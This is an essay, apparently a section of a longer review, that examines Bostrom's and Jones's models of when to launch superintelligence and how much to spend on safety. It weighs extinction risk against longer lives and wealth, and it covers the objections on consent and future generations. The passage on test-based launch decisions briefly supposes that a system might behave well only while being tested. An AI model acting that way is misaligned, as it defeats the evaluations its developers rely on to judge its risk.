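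### Why hurry first and pause later

Safety research may go fastest just after developers have built a system powerful enough to launch. Before then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the final one will be like. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

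Suppose the risk will be 20% when the system is ready. Work on the finished system halves the risk in the first year and then cuts it by 10% a year. The first year of waiting is worthwhile, since it raises the chance of success from 80% to 90% while 1 in 40 people die. After that, the 10% risk is below the 19% limit in the table, so people should launch. If research before the system was ready cut the risk by 5% a year, an extra year of it would have lowered the final risk only from 10% to 9.5%, and another 1 in 40 people would have died. This is why Bostrom advises developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly.

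The advice depends on developers being able to pause once the system is ready. If competition forces them to launch immediately, an extra year of earlier research cuts the final risk from 20% to 19%. That reduction isn't worth the wait at a death rate of 2.5%, but it is at 0.8%. So people who doubt that developers will pause may have good reason to slow development now, even if they count only existing people. If developers do pause, a death rate of 0.8% would justify continuing the pause for several more years.

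Longer delays make sense in this model when the initial risk is very high and falls slowly, for example when a 95% risk falls by 1% a year. If the risk is above 97% and will never fall, people should never launch. Longer delays also make sense if other medical advances greatly reduce ordinary mortality, while a rise in mortality favors a shorter delay. Bostrom thinks such a rise is more likely around the time such systems appear, because slightly weaker AI could help people make biological weapons or start wars.

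Deciding when to launch based on test results is more sensible than choosing a date in advance. Bostrom models developers who think the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. In his model, the probability that a system fails a test equals its risk. A single pass would lower the developers' estimate to about 20%, and a single failure would raise it to about 80%. They can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This approach assumes that dangerous systems usually fail the tests, so the results would be misleading if a system behaved well only while being tested.

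### Would more wealth justify the risk?

Bostrom's results come mostly from longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Chad Jones asks how much risk people should accept if AI mainly makes them richer. The planner in his model counts future generations as well as existing people, but gives less weight to the welfare of future generations.

In his first model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with another 10% of consumption. The planner should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the 1% risk of death then cancels out the 10% gain in consumption.

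The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (γ) and on the yearly risk of extinction from using AI. If that risk is 1% and γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33% total risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start in either case, because they should stop once a year of life is worth five times yearly consumption, and it is already worth six.

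Jones then considers a single risk that people take when they first adopt AI. These are the highest risks that would be worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

Infinite wealth isn't worth much when γ is 2 because the value of consumption has an upper limit. If a year of life is now worth 6 units, no amount of money can make it worth more than 7. Moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar result with a different model. When γ is above 1, its planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI accelerates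 growth.

Longer lives have no such limit in Jones's model. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. When γ is 2, this alone would justify an extinction risk of about 26%, and adding 10% growth raises the acceptable risk by only about three percentage points. Jones explains that extinction risk and a lower death rate are in the same units, since both change people's chances of staying alive.

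When AI brings only wealth, discounting the future less makes the planner more cautious, because more is at stake. But when AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk to about 91%. This figure depends partly on assuming that births continue at the same rate, so lower mortality makes the population larger forever. In a simpler example from Jones, where the number of births each year is fixed, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of 50%. Both results also assume that if people refuse the gamble now, no later generation will get longer lives. If a later launch would be safer, caring more about future generations is a reason to wait for it.

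In a second paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person of $85,000. Jones supposes that the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1% and that spending could remove at most half of it. If spending one year's output would remove half of that removable part, the United States should spend 15.8% of its output on safety every year for the decade. The figure falls to 8.3% if the total risk is 0.5%. By comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic because of a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

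These figures put no value on future generations. They are uncertain because nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk. Jones finds that spending nothing is best if the risk is low and the money would do little to reduce it, but in most of his scenarios it is worth spending at least 1% of output on safety. Caring only about people alive now can therefore favour an early launch and still require far more spending on safety.

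### Would the same reasoning permit mass killing?

Suppose someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%, chosen at random. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than the 40 years people would otherwise have, so the killing passes the go/no-go test. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of people who die, so killing 97% of people counts the same in the calculation as a 97% chance that everyone dies.

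Most people would find the killing monstrous, but if we care even slightly about humanity continuing, the gamble is worse, because the survivors of the killing could have children and rebuild. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes the related point that parents can partly make up for their own deaths by leaving children behind, but not if everyone dies. Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population, and that many people would want to be more cautious about extinction.

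Bostrom has replied to critics that the 97% threshold shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that his later models include other considerations. He adds that rounding up and killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the consequences are the same. He also points out that a random killing gives everyone an equal chance but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would object to.

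These distinctions are reasonable, but they don't remove the problem. The timing model only lowers the acceptable risk. People in the earlier example would still launch at a risk of 32%, which in the model is equivalent to killing nearly a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Developers who knowingly launch a system with that risk are doing more than allowing technology to progress. If there is a moral rule against imposing deadly risks on people, it applies to them too, and none of the models includes such a rule.

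### Are the medical gains real?

The 1,400 years are an assumption about what superintelligence could do, and nobody has evidence that it would do this for everyone. The go/no-go limit stays fairly high even with considerable doubt about the medicine, but not with extreme doubt. Suppose a successful launch had only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise left them with 40. They could then expect 176 years after success, and the limit would fall from 97% to 77%. If the chance were 1%, the limit would be about 25%.

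Existing people might also live longer in other ways. If ordinary medicine or more limited AI cut the death rate by 90%, the wait in the example would grow from nine years to about 53. Bostrom gives a similar case in which people wait 50 years. He thinks large reductions are unlikely to come quickly, since treatments need long trials and then have to reach people worldwide. But he doesn't estimate how likely they are over several decades, and that estimate could easily change the answer. Besides success or death, a launch could also lead to powerful people using an obedient superintelligence to rule over everyone else. Life under them could be worse than it is now, which would make an early launch less attractive.

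### Children and the future of humanity

People alive now care about others as well as about how long and how well they live themselves, but Bostrom thinks this makes little difference. A grandmother might accept a delay to protect her grandchildren, but her grandchildren might want to hurry to save her, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that he cares about future generations, so an analysis limited to existing people's own welfare leaves out one of his preferences. Most people would probably be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if everybody now alive could still live happily. A person-affecting view that respects people's preferences should give some weight to the wish for humanity to continue, since the people who have that wish already exist.

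The strength of the preference is disputed. Governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries, but Bostrom has pointed out in reply to critics that governments spend far more on services for present citizens and often leave debts to later ones. This suggests that people care much less about future generations than a utilitarian with the impersonal view would.

Even a weak concern for later generations can make the wait much longer, though. Suppose people who aren't longtermists were still willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

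### Who would agree to the operation?

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts they would get it. He expects that the average person would think it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000.

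This is a guess about a survey that Häggström hasn't carried out, and people's first reactions to such a strange offer may not be their considered views. Refusing to launch also harms some people without their consent, such as dying patients who would gladly take the risk. But launching superintelligence for them would put everyone at risk, whereas a patient who takes an experimental drug usually endangers nobody else. Some public procedure for deciding therefore seems necessary. A majority vote is the obvious candidate, but it would still expose the minority to a risk they had rejected.

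Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy defence. The paper argues for moving fast, but if anyone calls this reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Bostrom has said almost exactly this. He says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it after considering everything. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex view, and that philosophers can make progress by studying the parts separately, as he did with the impersonal view in 2003.

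The method is legitimate. The paper states in its abstract and conclusion that it takes a person-affecting view, and it says its analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. But the surgery comparison depends on that view. For someone who also wants humanity to continue, an operation that might kill every future patient too calls for much more caution than one that might kill only the current patient.
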